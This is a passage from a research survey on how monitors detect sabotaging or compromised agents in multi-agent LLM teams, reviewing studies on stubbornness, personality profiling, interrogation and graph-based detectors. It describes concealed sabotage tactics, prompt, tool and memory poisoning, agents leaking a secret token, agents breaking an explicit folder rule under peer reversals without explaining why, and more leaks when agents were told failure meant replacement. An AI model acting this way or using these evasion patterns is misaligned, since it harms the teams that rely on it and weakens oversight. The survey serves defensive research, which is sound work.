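How reliably stubbornness can reveal a compromised agent depends on how many honest agents are also stubborn. An honest agent may have good reason to be, such as knowing the right answer. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, put questions to 23 open-weight models, first alone and then with a note that several peers had all given the same different answer. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, four unanimous wrong peers made the models switch to the wrong answer on 22.8% of the questions they had got right alone. On SimpleQA, which tests isolated facts, the figure was 71.0%.

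More accurate models yielded less often, with a correlation of −0.64 between accuracy and rate of yielding on MMLU, and −0.92 across the test's 57 subjects. Some of the answers that models gave up were probably lucky guesses. Hussain and Nielbo found that four peers overturned 14.7% of the MMLU answers that models had already kept when one peer was wrong, compared with 73.4% of the others. An agent that holds its ground therefore often knows the subject.

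An observer who knows the right answers can partly distinguish an agent that judges each claim on its merits from one that never yields. Both resist the group when the group is wrong. When the agent is wrong and the group is right, only the first kind accepts correction. Hussain and Nielbo call the rate at which a model accepts correction in such cases its receptivity.

Attempts to protect honest agents from manipulation also make them less receptive to correction. The strongest published method that Hussain and Nielbo tested, a prompt technique called Reflection, helped models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct MMLU answers, but they accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections. Hardening an honest agent this way makes it look more like a saboteur that ignores corrections. The exception was asking models to reason before answering, which improved both figures on MMLU subjects where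 they could work out the answer themselves.

Agents can also differ in stubbornness when there is no right answer. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 24 agents had to settle on one of three meaningless five-letter labels. Eight agents each ran on a large, medium and small model from the same family, and each model's agents began with a memory full of their own label. At each step, one agent stated a label and another added it to its memory. In all seven families tested, the group most often adopted the strongest model's label. In a version with two models and two labels, the group settled on the larger model's label in 67% to 83% of runs, and the larger model's agents moved much less from their starting position than the smaller model's agents did.

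Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to larger models amplifying whichever label is most common in their memory, so a few contrary messages hardly change their output. An observer looking for the agent that yields least and influences the others most would pick out the larger model.

The evidence on how model size relates to yielding is inconsistent, so an observer cannot reliably correct for size. Hussain and Nielbo found no relation between the two. In the social scenarios of *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), the least capable model, GPT-4o-mini, conformed least, in 64% of cases. Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 92%, and the much stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro in 79%. Minegishi and colleagues compared models within one family on a task that required no knowledge, which may explain part of the disagreement. For now, an observer has to measure each model on the task in question.

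### The same agent in a different situation

Measuring an agent's stubbornness once may not be enough, because the colour-agreement experiments of October 2026 suggest that it isn't stable. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, 36 agents on a network chose red or blue for up to 50 rounds. Half preferred red and half preferred blue. An agent earned £0.20 if everyone agreed on its preferred colour, £0.15 if everyone agreed on the other, and nothing without unanimity. The experimenters measured each agent's stubbornness as the share of rounds in which it chose against most of its neighbours.

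Letting agents communicate raised this measure for Qwen 2.5 32B and Mistral Large and lowered it for the two smallest models, Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were stubborn with or without communication. The label given to the other players could also matter. When the prompt called them humans and everyone could message the whole network, Qwen 2.5 72B never left its preferred colour in 30 games.

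These games had no planted saboteur. The stubborn agents were following an incentive the experimenters had given them, yet games with more stubborn choices reached the common goal of agreement less often (a correlation of −0.44). The measure of stubbornness also depends on an agent's position, since an agent surrounded by its preferred colour can't register as stubborn, however firmly it would resist pressure to change.

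Hussain and Nielbo found that a model's rank can change with the kind of question. The 23 models ranked in almost the same order on the two multiple-choice tests, but in a considerably different order on SimpleQA. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat was the steadiest model on both multiple-choice tests but gave up 63.0% of its correct SimpleQA answers. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, conformity ranged from 49% to 99% across models in education scenarios, but exceeded 84% for every model in social and workplace scenarios.

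The same agent can also look suggestible or stubborn depending on what others propose. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six recent models to fill a gap in a sentence. They put each question to each model 100 times, alone and again with invented participants who all chose the word the model had favoured less. With ten participants, the share of answers using that word rose by 49 percentage points if the model often produced it when alone. The rise was 30 points for a new word close in meaning to the model's favourite, and zero for a word far from it. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a manipulator could exploit this by leading an agent through small, plausible steps, though they didn't test it.

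An agent's response also depends on who is speaking. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) confronted 12 open-weight models with seven peers who agreed on a wrong answer. The models adopted that answer in 13.3% of cases when nobody had a group label, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another. Even an arbitrary division into blue and green reduced conformity to the other colour, to 4.2%. Asking the models to reason first halved the rate without labels, to 6.7%, and removed most of the group effects.

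Rank can have a similar influence. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes an experiment in which agents cast as subordinates were easier to persuade than those cast as their superiors, and more likely to follow unsafe requests. PsyPost's *artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* reports that group size also matters: De Marzo and colleagues found that the majority had less influence on most models as groups grew. An observer who profiled an agent in a small team may therefore think it has turned stubborn after it joins a larger one.

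### Convergence without response

Suggestibility seems easier to recognise than stubbornness because a suggestible agent visibly moves towards its peers, though an agent may end up near a peer for some other reason. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, tested this with a foraging game that 764 people had already played. Players choose one of nine numbered locations, and higher numbers bring more reward but a greater risk of a predator attack. After 120 trials alone, they play another 60 in pairs. Each member chooses a location, and the pair forages at the midpoint and shares the result.

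All 800 agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, with short personas in the prompt that made them risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking. In pairs, the risk-averse agents took more risk and the risk-seeking ones took less, as people do. An observer who compared only the averages before and after pairing would conclude that the agents had adjusted to each other.

The trial-by-trial record didn't support that conclusion. After seeing their partner move closer, people tended to make a complementary move, with an estimated effect of −0.147. For the agents the effect was −0.016, which was indistinguishable from zero. The agents also reacted only weakly to their distance from their partner, and in a fitted model 42% of them put zero or negative weight on the partner's outcome. Okada and colleagues found that agents were more likely to compromise when it raised their own reward, so pursuit of reward may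 explain much of the convergence. The study tested only one model, and others may respond more to their partners.

The personas had a very large effect on how the agents behaved alone. Their average location was 3.11 for the averse persona, 4.45 for the neutral one and 7.18 for the risky one, and the predator caught the risky agents in 58% of trials and the averse agents in 14.5%. An operator who rewrites a persona can therefore change an agent's behaviour as much as an attacker might. The trait depends on both the model and the prompt, and an observer who sees neither can't tell who changed it.

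### What agents report about themselves

Asking an agent about its tendencies would take less effort than observing it over many rounds. In the foraging game, each agent divided the credit or blame for every outcome between itself and its partner. People who weighed their partner's interests more heavily in their choices were also less self-serving in assigning credit. This link was weaker among agents, and it disappeared once Okada and colleagues accounted for the distance between partners. An agent's account of its share in the result therefore didn't predict how far it would compromise.

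Questionnaires face the same problem. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour in four tasks. Scores on the Big Five, broad human personality traits such as agreeableness, did not predict behaviour. Questions about the specific behaviour in the task predicted it better. In the three tasks that involved deliberate choice, their average correlation with behaviour was 0.40, about the same as for people. But this held only when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, where the model could still see its earlier answers.

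The task closest to suggestibility measured sycophancy, using a version of Solomon Asch's experiments on people facing a unanimous wrong majority. In this task, the link between the models' stated intentions and their behaviour collapsed when Kocielnik and colleagues put the questionnaire in a separate conversation. The behaviour was not consistent from one conversation to the next, so the questionnaire had hardly any stable trait to measure. Giving the models personas made their answers more consistent across conversations, but the answers still didn't predict behaviour.

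One possible objection is that questionnaires written for people use the wrong vocabulary for models. *The Personality Illusion*, a 2025 study, used such questionnaires when it reported a gap between self-description and behaviour in 12 open models.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) addressed this objection with a 100-item questionnaire built around five traits on which language models differ. It compared the models' answers with 151 people's ratings of the same traits in 2,500 samples of the models' open-ended text. The answers and ratings agreed only on verbosity. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) kept the human traits but derived its test scenarios directly from the questionnaire statements for those traits. Self-reports still predicted behaviour poorly across 25 models.

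### Argument and example

An agent can even be stubborn and suggestible towards the same teammates on the same question, depending on how they try to influence it. Laurmaa and his colleagues at Check Point, a security company, demonstrated this in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*. They placed an agent in a simulated finance team and forbade it to open a certain folder. The report it had to finish required a file from that folder, so the agent could obey only by reporting the problem and asking for help. Ten teammates posted updates on a shared board, which the agent saw before every step. The experimenters had scripted all the teammates' messages, so they could repeat each condition hundreds of times and change one thing at a time.

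The scenario was adjusted so that the agent would break the rule about half the time. Because the agent's behaviour varied, each series of runs had its own baseline.

| Series | What the teammates did | Runs in which the agent opened the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and single reversal | Nothing (baseline) | 33% |
| | Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 11% |
| | Argued that the benefits outweighed the cost | 9% |
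| | Asked the agent to return a favour | 17% |
| | One teammate reversed its decision to comply | 48% |
| Main experiment | No reversals (baseline) | 44% |
| | Four teammates reversed | 74% |
| | Eight teammates reversed | 98% |

In a reversal, a teammate first promised to obey the rule and later reported that it had reconsidered and opened the file. The teammate gave no reason and didn't ask the agent to do the same. The same agent would have seemed stubborn to an observer who tested it with arguments and highly suggestible to one who tested it with reversals.

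Laurmaa suggests that a reversal looks like a sign of new information, while open advocacy is easy to recognise as pressure. That is plausible, but the write-up describes no condition in which teammates open the folder from the start and simply mention it, so it is hard to tell whether the change of mind matters or only the absence of pressure. Hussain and Nielbo's results offer some independent support for the idea that pressure can backfire. Models switched to the wrong peers' answer on 22.8% of MMLU questions when the peers just stated it, 18.6% when they claimed to be certain, and 24.9% when they gave a one-line reason, so argument doesn't always backfire.

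Check Point sells software for controlling agents, and Laurmaa's article ends by promoting it, so the company has a commercial interest in alarming results. He doesn't name the model or give the margin of error. A report on the Japanese technology site @IT, *「AIは仲間がルールを破ると自分も破る」 違反率98％の実験結果が人間過ぎた*, dates the announcement to 12 October 2026 and cautions that one model in one controlled scenario can't establish a general rate. The calibration also matters, because an agent that starts undecided is easier to sway either way. The direction of the effects is therefore more credible than the 98% violation rate.

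In more than 400 violations that followed at least one reversal, the agent never mentioned a teammate as a reason, and in about 90% of them it gave no explanation. Judging from its log alone, it would seem to have broken an explicit rule for no visible reason, as a compromised agent might. Only the teammates' earlier messages, in the order the agent read them, suggest that the teammates influenced it.

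### Uses that survive

Traits are more useful for comparing an agent with its own past than for comparing it with other agents. Suppose an agent's record shows small moves in only 10% of rounds, and a saboteur would make them in 80%. One small move then has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises the probability that the agent is compromised from 10% to 47%. In the earlier example, where the observer knew only how honest agents behave in general, the same move raised it to 18%. The record helps because it makes it much less likely that the agent is honest and has simply always been stubborn.

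Comparing an agent with its own earlier behaviour is fair only if the situation has stayed the same. New peers, a different kind of question, a larger group or a rewritten persona can each change an honest agent's behaviour. An operator who can query the agent directly could control for this with the repeated sampling that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou used. The operator could put one fixed situation to the agent 100 times while trusting it, do so again later, and test whether the answers have changed more than chance would explain. Sycophancy varied greatly between conversations in Kocielnik and colleagues' study, so the first set of runs should cover many conversations. A baseline can't expose an agent that was hostile from the beginning, because its record contains no honest period.

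Suggestibility can help an observer predict which honest agents an attacker will mislead. TechRadar's *Study finds AI agents will share secrets if they get offered help* describes a test by the company AE Studio, in which coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while guarding a secret token. On a forum, 24 other agents offered the solution, but only if the coding agent shared the token and ran a setup script. Agents gave up the token in 15% of 181 trials and ran the script in 24%, compared with 2% and 0% on an ordinary forum. GPT-6.1-Sol refused in all 50 of its trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for many of the leaks. Fifty refusals are still consistent with a true failure rate of about 6%, but the difference between models is large enough to help an operator decide where to put secrets and which agents to monitor most closely.

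An agent's behaviour also depends on the situation. Telling the agents that failure would lead to their replacement raised the share that ran the script from 19% to 34%. On SimpleQA, the models Hussain and Nielbo tested gave way more often when the answer was a number or a date than when it was a person's name. If a suggestible agent adopts a bad answer, the observer should check whose messages it had read. The agent's final position may also help identify the source of the influence, as in the stubborn and suggestible pairs that Chen and colleagues studied.

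Stubbornness can also justify a closer look. In the example with mixed honest agents, two small moves raised suspicion of an agent from 10% to 26%. That is enough to justify checking its messages against the log first, or replacing it with a neutral agent in a replay, but not enough to exclude it. Wrongly excluding an agent can harm the group. When Hussain and Nielbo added one correct dissenter to a wrong majority, the rate at which models abandoned correct answers fell from 22.8% to 15.3% on MMLU and from 71.0% to 54.9% on SimpleQA. An observer who removes a stubborn agent may therefore be removing the one that keeps the others from following a saboteur.

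## Can personality profiling and questioning expose a hidden aim?

Stubbornness is poor evidence of a hidden aim because many honest agents are stubborn too. Dishonesty would be much better evidence, if an observer could measure it. Some researchers have tried to do so with tools from psychology and police work, giving agents personality tests, rating their honesty from their messages, and questioning the ones that look suspicious.

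### A test for dark traits

*PsySafe* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave agents a twelve-item questionnaire adapted from a short test of the "dark triad", psychologists' name for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The items cover tendencies such as manipulating others, lying, feeling no remorse and wanting status. The agent answers that each item doesn't apply, applies somewhat or definitely applies, which scores 1, 5 or 9 points, so totals range from 12 to 108.

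They then corrupted agents by writing dark traits into their prompts, ran them in four agent frameworks, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo judge whether each action was dangerous. Untouched systems averaged 26 to 37 points, while systems attacked through both the agents' prompts and the user's input averaged 68 to 88. Across the four frameworks, the correlation between an agent's score and dangerous behaviour was 0.41.

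That correlation is hard to interpret because the hostile prompt described the agent as deceitful and indifferent to others, and ordered it to answer questions in that character. Asking the agent in a questionnaire whether it lies therefore mostly tests whether it has followed the prompt. An insider instructed to hide its aim could deny having these traits.

The scores also do not rank different models by how dangerously they behave. After the attack, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 99.6 points on dangerous tasks, and at least one agent behaved dangerously in 30.8% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lower, at 83.3, but its rate of dangerous behaviour was 98.4%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can get a safe score and still do something dangerous.

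They also used the test in a defence. A "doctor" agent rewrites the system prompt of any agent that scores too high, then retests it until its score falls below 20. On harmless tasks, this cut the share of runs with any dangerous behaviour from 100% to 21.6%. A "police" agent that only criticised the others' outputs left that share at 100%, though it reduced how often every agent misbehaved at once.

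The doctor's success doesn't show that the test can pick out corrupted agents. Untouched systems also averaged well above 20 points, so the doctor would presumably have treated many healthy agents too. The doctor also needs to read and rewrite system prompts, which an outside observer can't do.

### Scoring agents from what they write

*Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentXposed, a detector for an observer without that access. A language model rates each agent's personality from its messages, so the method doesn't rely on self-reports, which have predicted agents' behaviour poorly.

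The ratings use HEXACO, a model of human personality associated with the psychologists Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee. Its six traits are Honesty-Humility, Emotionality, Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Openness. Xie and colleagues chose the model for its Honesty-Humility trait, which runs from deceitful to sincere, because psychologists have linked low scores on that trait to deceptive and exploitative behaviour in people.

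The judge begins by giving the agent a score from 1 to 10 on each trait, using its role description, its early work and its messages. As the conversation continues, the judge updates the scores. If $s_{i,t}^{(k)}$ is the score of agent $i$ on trait $k$ after turn $t$, the agent's average change is

$$\Delta_{i,t} = \frac{1}{6} \sum_{k=1}^{6} \left| s_{i,t}^{(k)} - s_{i,0}^{(k)} \right|.$$

Once the change in an agent's personality scores exceeds a threshold, which Xie and colleagues set at 1, AgentXposed questions the agent. It bases its questions on that agent's conversation, adapts them to each reply, and updates the scores again. It then uses the size of the final change to decide whether to identify the agent as malicious.

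Suppose an agent's Honesty-Humility falls from 7 to 3, its Conscientiousness from 7 to 5 and its Agreeableness from 6 to 5, while the other three traits stay the same. The changes add up to 7, an average of 1.17 across the six traits, so questioning begins. But the formula ignores the direction of a change and weights all traits equally, even though Honesty-Humility motivated the choice of HEXACO. An agent whose Honesty-Humility rose from 3 to 7, with the other changes reversed too, would also get 1.17. So would one that only became chattier, more anxious and more inventive, if those changes also added up to 7.

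An agent that was hostile from its first message is also a problem, because its behaviour may never change. A detailed case from Xie and colleagues suggests how the method could still catch it. The suspect started with a neutral profile, before it had said anything, and its first answer lowered its scores. That drop is useful, but it measures how far the judge's opinion moved from neutral rather than a change in the agent. The case also uses a weighted score and a comparison with the team average, neither of which appears in the formula, so it is unclear which rule produced the published results.

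### Borrowing from police interrogation

The questioning stage draws on the Reid technique, a method of interrogating criminal suspects. *The Cutting Edge of Confession Evidence* reports that the Reid manual has set the standard for US interrogations for over half a century. John E. Reid and Associates, the firm that teaches the method, describes its three phases in *Clarifying Misinformation about The Reid Technique* (2012). Investigators analyse the facts of the case, hold a non-confrontational interview and, where appropriate, follow it with a nine-step interrogation. A study by the Intelligence Science Board (2006) found that almost all interrogation manuals cover the same topics, including reading the suspect's behaviour, detecting deceit and securing a confession.

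Critics say the interview can lead investigators to the wrong person. John E. Reid and Associates quote an article that describes it as 15 to 20 "behavior provoking questions" used to judge from demeanour whether someone is lying. Kassin (2006), a psychologist who studies confessions, calls the interview a "platform for bias and error" and writes that investigators often target innocent people for interrogation without any evidence.

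People are also bad at spotting lies. Criminal Legal News' *Deceiving Themselves* summarises a 2006 review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, which covered 206 studies and 24,483 observers. Neither students nor law enforcement experts distinguished true statements from false ones more than 54% of the time.

In *Common Erroneous and False Statements About the Reid Technique*, the firm objects that the people in such studies had little at stake, that the interviewers lacked training, and that most studies didn't first establish how each person normally behaves. It also agrees with its critics that no behaviour is unique to lying. It denies that the technique causes false confessions, and its guide *The Essential Elements of the Reid Technique* says investigators must corroborate a confession, for example with the location of a murder weapon. *The Cutting Edge of Confession Evidence* treats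 the method's responsibility for false confessions as one of the unresolved questions that have delayed reform.

AgentXposed establishes a baseline, which answers one of the firm's objections to the laboratory studies. But its interrogation prompt has no equivalent of corroboration. The prompt tells the questioner to challenge inconsistencies, present evidence of possible deception, and play down the seriousness of deception to encourage an admission. It also tells the questioner to explore the agent's disagreements with the consensus, which could pressure an honest agent that is right to disagree.

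A suggestible agent might confess to something it hadn't done, just as the models in Hussain and Nielbo's experiments abandoned correct answers under peer pressure. Xie and colleagues don't report how often honest agents made false admissions, or how well AgentXposed works without the questioning stage, so the Reid technique's contribution to the results is unknown.

### Four concealed behaviours

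Xie and colleagues tested the method on four types of agent, all prompted to harm the team's work while appearing helpful. One type argues for an inferior option that it can defend as safer or simpler. Another gradually shifts the question until the team is solving a related problem nobody asked about. A third presents false claims as expert consensus, for instance by recommending a software library that doesn't exist. The last delays the team with long, apparently careful analysis.

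All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4o handled evaluation. Each team had one of three communication structures. In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out the work and collects the results. In a decentralised team, peers discuss the problem and vote. In a layered team, the work passes from an analyst to a solver to a validator. Each attacked team had one malicious agent in a random position.

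In decentralised teams, an agent that shifted the question lowered accuracy on the programming tasks of HumanEval from 84% to 51%, and one that asserted false facts lowered it to 55%. Pressing an inferior option lowered accuracy on MMLU from 85% to 73%. Delay left MMLU accuracy at 83% but raised the average number of tokens per question from about 6,500 to 10,900, which makes the system slower and more expensive to run.

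Xie and colleagues ran their detection tests only on the logs of MMLU questions. They report percentages, all of which are consistent with 80 malicious agents in each condition. In the inferior-option condition with layered teams, precision was 83.78% and recall was 77.5%, which corresponds to 62 malicious agents found and 12 honest agents wrongly accused. The table gives counts reconstructed in the same way for every condition.

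| Concealed behaviour | Layered | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing an inferior option | 62 found, 12 wrongly accused | 60 found, 14 wrongly accused | 59 found, 13 wrongly accused |
| Shifting the question | 56 found, 15 wrongly accused | 55 found, 16 wrongly accused | 53 found, 15 wrongly accused |
| Asserting false facts | 54 found, 14 wrongly accused | 53 found, 16 wrongly accused | 54 found, 15 wrongly accused |
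| Causing delay | 51 found, 14 wrongly accused | 48 found, 16 wrongly accused | 45 found, 14 wrongly accused |

AgentXposed did worst on delay attacks in decentralised teams, where it missed 35 of the 80 malicious agents, a recall of 56.25%. Xie and colleagues write that F1 stayed above 71 for all attacks in decentralised teams, but their table gives 64.75 for delay.

The number of wrongly accused agents varies little between conditions, from 12 to 16. The roles in the layered team suggest that each malicious agent had two honest teammates. If so, each condition had 160 honest agents, and AgentXposed wrongly accused 7.5% to 10% of them. One in three agents would also have been malicious, and precision would be lower in systems where malicious agents are rarer.

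AgentXposed did much better against agents that made little effort to hide. Xie and colleagues tried two such attacks, one in which the agent confidently stated invented facts and one adapted from PsySafe's dark traits. In centralised teams, F1 was above 89 for both, with recall as high as 95%. A detector's high score on overt attacks is therefore a poor predictor of its performance against an agent told to be subtle.

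MMLU may also have made detection easier, because its questions have known answers and the judge often knows them. In the detailed case, the correct answer was the Battle of Badr, and the suspect argued for the Battle of Uhud. The judge lowered the suspect's scores for Honesty-Humility, Agreeableness and Conscientiousness partly because it wouldn't accept the established fact. An honest agent that misremembered the battle might have received the same scores. The results fit this explanation fairly well, since arguing for an inferior option was the easiest aim to detect, and causing delay, which rarely produces a wrong answer, was the hardest. Xie and colleagues could have checked this by comparing malicious agents with honest agents that gave the same wrong answer.

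### Did HEXACO make the difference?

Xie and colleagues also tested whether the choice of personality model matters by running versions with the Big Five and the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people by broad preferences such as introversion or extraversion. HEXACO had the highest F1 in all twelve combinations of behaviour and structure. The figures for an inferior option in layered teams are below, with counts again reconstructed from the percentages.

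| Personality model | F1 | Found, of 80 | Wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEXACO | 80.52 | 62 | 12 |
| MBTI | 73.55 | 57 | 18 |
| Big Five | 68.87 | 52 | 19 |

Some of the gaps are small. For false facts in layered teams, the HEXACO and MBTI versions each found 54 malicious agents, but HEXACO wrongly flagged 14 honest agents and MBTI 19. Still, the HEXACO version led in all twelve comparisons, which is unlikely to be luck, so it was probably the better detector.

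The prompts differed in more than their list of traits, so this result doesn't mean HEXACO is the better theory of agents' personalities. The HEXACO prompt told the judge to look for needless complication, irrelevant factors, opinions presented as facts, and attempts to steer the group towards inferior solutions, which nearly describes the four attacks. The Big Five prompt mostly gave general hints, such as that low Agreeableness may indicate a tendency to manipulate. The HEXACO prompt also reminded the judge, when the judge updated the scores, that there might be no malicious behaviour. The Big Five prompt gave that reminder only at the baseline stage, which may explain some of its additional false accusations. Xie and colleagues don't print the MBTI prompt, so readers can't compare it in the same way.

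The results so far show only that the HEXACO prompt worked better than two others. One obvious advantage of HEXACO is that the judge rates honesty directly, but this doesn't require a theory of personality. A fairer experiment would give every version the same list of warning signs and the same reminder, and add a version in which the judge only rates how honest each agent seems, from 0 to 10. If this simple version did as well as the HEXACO one, the other five traits would be unnecessary.

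Traits can be used without deciding whether agents have personalities. *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) treats a trait as a summary of any stable behaviour that matters to the task, such as repeated failures or drifting away from the goal. A low Honesty-Humility score in AgentXposed could likewise mean only that the agent keeps dismissing valid information, which an observer can check against the log.

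The same trait can also help one team and harm another. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) reports that one trait had fundamentally different effects across three kinds of task. It also cites earlier work in which agreeable agents conceded more in negotiations. An operator might therefore want low Agreeableness in a negotiating agent, even though the Big Five prompt treats it as a possible sign of manipulation.

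### Removing the suspect or redirecting it

Xie and colleagues tried both removing flagged agents from the team and keeping but redirecting them. To redirect an agent, the system poses as the client and reminds the agent of its role and task over several turns. This requires no access to the agent's settings, but it leaves any hostile instructions in place, so it works only if the agent follows the reminders instead.

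They tested both on five sets of tasks, using only agents that pushed for an inferior option. Removal helped most on knowledge and arithmetic questions, where it raised accuracy by around 10 percentage points in several settings. Redirection usually helped less. But on HumanEval, removal lowered accuracy in all three communication structures, while redirection raised it by 2 to 4 points.

Xie and colleagues suggest that programming benefits from having more agents, so losing one hurts performance. This is less certain given their separate test on HumanEval with an agent that shifted the question, where accuracy fell from 56% to 31% as decentralised teams grew from three agents to six. That test used a different attack, so it doesn't rule out their explanation. Another possibility is that the team lost an essential role. In a layered team, the prompt forbids the analyst from writing the final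 code, so removing the solver, whether malicious or wrongly accused, leaves the validator with nothing to validate.

Other researchers have since compared AgentXposed with their own defences. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used attacks that plant misleading material in agents' prompts, tools or memories. It measured the share of agents that gave malicious or incorrect outputs after three rounds, so a lower figure is better. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini.

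| Attack | No defence | Redirection | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, commonsense questions | 59.3% | 55.3% | 49.0% |
| Prompts, MMLU | 41.0% | 42.0% | 40.7% |
| Prompts, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 18.0% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
| Tools | 67.5% | 49.0% | 50.3% |
| Memory | 38.3% | 27.0% | 25.3% |

Both responses helped against tool and memory attacks, but they made almost no difference on MMLU and made results worse on mathematics. With a larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, redirection cut the figure for tool attacks from 14.3% to 5.0%, but neither response changed any other result by more than four points.

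*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared AgentXposed with its own defence, and AgentXposed again made results on mathematics worse. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the share of agents giving bad outputs rose in all four communication structures tested. In a tree-shaped network, it rose from 23.3% with no defence to 43.0% with AgentXposed.

The two studies don't retest the original detection results. They used different attacks and measured how agents performed after the response, not whether AgentXposed had flagged the right ones. Both groups were also promoting their own methods, so they had little reason to tune a competitor carefully. Even so, both found harm on mathematics, which is a reason for caution, particularly because Xie and colleagues had reported that removal worked well on arithmetic.

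Wrongly removing an honest agent could explain part of the harm. If three of eight agents are giving bad answers, removing one of the other five raises their share from 37.5% to 43%. But this can't explain why redirection also made things worse on GSM8K, because redirection removes no agents. Perhaps the repeated reminders led some honest agents to abandon correct answers, much as peer pressure does. Researchers could test this by redirecting agents they know to be honest and counting how many keep their correct answers.

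## How do detectors find the agent that does not fit the group?

AgentXposed rates each agent on its own. Other detectors compare each agent's messages with those of the rest of the group and take into account who talks to whom. They look for the agent that doesn't fit, so they need no theory of personality or honesty. But they work only if honest agents write fairly alike and compromised agents write differently from them.

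### A conversation as a graph

These detectors represent a conversation as a graph. Each agent is a node, and each message channel from one agent to another is an edge. In a chain, each agent passes its message to the next. In a star, a central agent exchanges messages with all the others, which don't message each other. In the line game, every agent receives messages from every other agent, so the graph is complete.

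These detectors use a language model to turn each message into a vector, called its embedding, as Sun and colleagues' classifier does. Most use SentenceBERT, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

An embedding captures a message's topic and style better than its truth. "Let's meet at 10" and "Let's meet at 18" differ by one number, so their vectors are probably very similar, even if only one sender is a saboteur.

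### Training on labelled attackers

G-Safeguard, the supervised detector from 2025, gives each agent's node a vector embedding of everything the agent has written so far, and each edge a vector that summarises the messages sent along it. A graph neural network then updates the nodes in several layers, each of which combines an agent's vector with those of the agents that write to it and of their messages to it. After two layers, an agent's vector also carries information about agents two steps away. A final step turns each agent's vector into a probability that the agent is under attack.

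Wang and colleagues created labelled examples by making some GPT-4o-mini agents attackers and generating conversations among the agents on networks ranging from sparse to complete. After each round, G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing links of every agent it flags, so flagged agents still receive messages but can no longer influence other agents.

They tested it on chains, trees, stars and random networks, with five language models and three attacks. In prompt attacks, attackers are instructed to push wrong answers to questions from CommonsenseQA (CSQA), MMLU or GSM8K. Tool attacks use harmful tool instructions from the InjecAgent collection, and memory attacks plant false entries that the attacker then repeats. The attack success rate is the share of agents that behave maliciously or answer incorrectly. The results below are for star networks.

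| Model and attack | Before discussion | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompts (CSQA) | 29.1% | 48.8% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompts (CSQA) | 24.7% | 74.4% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, memory | 8.5% | 50.6% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tools | 2.7% | 40.2% | 3.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, tools | 6.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% |

G-Safeguard usually stopped most of the spread. Averaged over the five models, it lowered the success of prompt attacks on CSQA by about 18 percentage points in chains and trees and 25 in stars and random networks, where attacks had spread further without it. But with Claude 3.5 Haiku, it made tool attacks more successful in all four kinds of network. Perhaps it silenced honest agents whose objections had been helping the others.

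These figures measure harm after the links were cut. On detection, Wang and colleagues report that G-Safeguard recognised attackers with over 80% accuracy when the agents had different roles. If three of eight agents are attackers, as in later tests modelled on this one, a detector that flags no agents would be 62.5% accurate.

G-Safeguard also worked on systems much larger than those it was trained on. After training on groups of eight agents, it cut the attack success rate in a system of 65 from 50.8% to 11.5%.

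### Training on normal conversations

Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, avoided the need for labelled attacks by training an anomaly detector only on conversations without attackers.

BlindGuard describes each agent by the embedding of its own response, the average embedding of its neighbours' responses, and the average over the whole system. A small network compresses these three into one vector, $z_i$. When every agent receives messages from every other agent, as in the line game, an agent's neighbours are all the other agents, so the two averages are nearly the same.

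Because the training conversations contain no attackers, BlindGuard makes artificial ones. It picks some agents at random and adds noise to their embeddings:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \alpha \, \lVert x_i \rVert \, \frac{\epsilon_i}{\lVert \epsilon_i \rVert}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the original embedding, $\epsilon_i$ is a random vector that gives the direction of the change, and $\alpha$ sets its size. Miao and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.8$, so the noise is 80% as long as the embedding. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the original vector, so the corrupted embedding has a similarity of about 0.78 to the original. This is a crude imitation of an attack, because the noise can point anywhere, whereas a persuasive wrong answer moves the text towards that answer.

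A contrastive loss then compares agents with one another and trains the network to give similar vectors to agents with the same label (normal or corrupted) and dissimilar vectors to agents with different labels.

When BlindGuard monitors a new conversation, it gives each of the $N$ agents an anomaly score equal to its negative average similarity to all agents:

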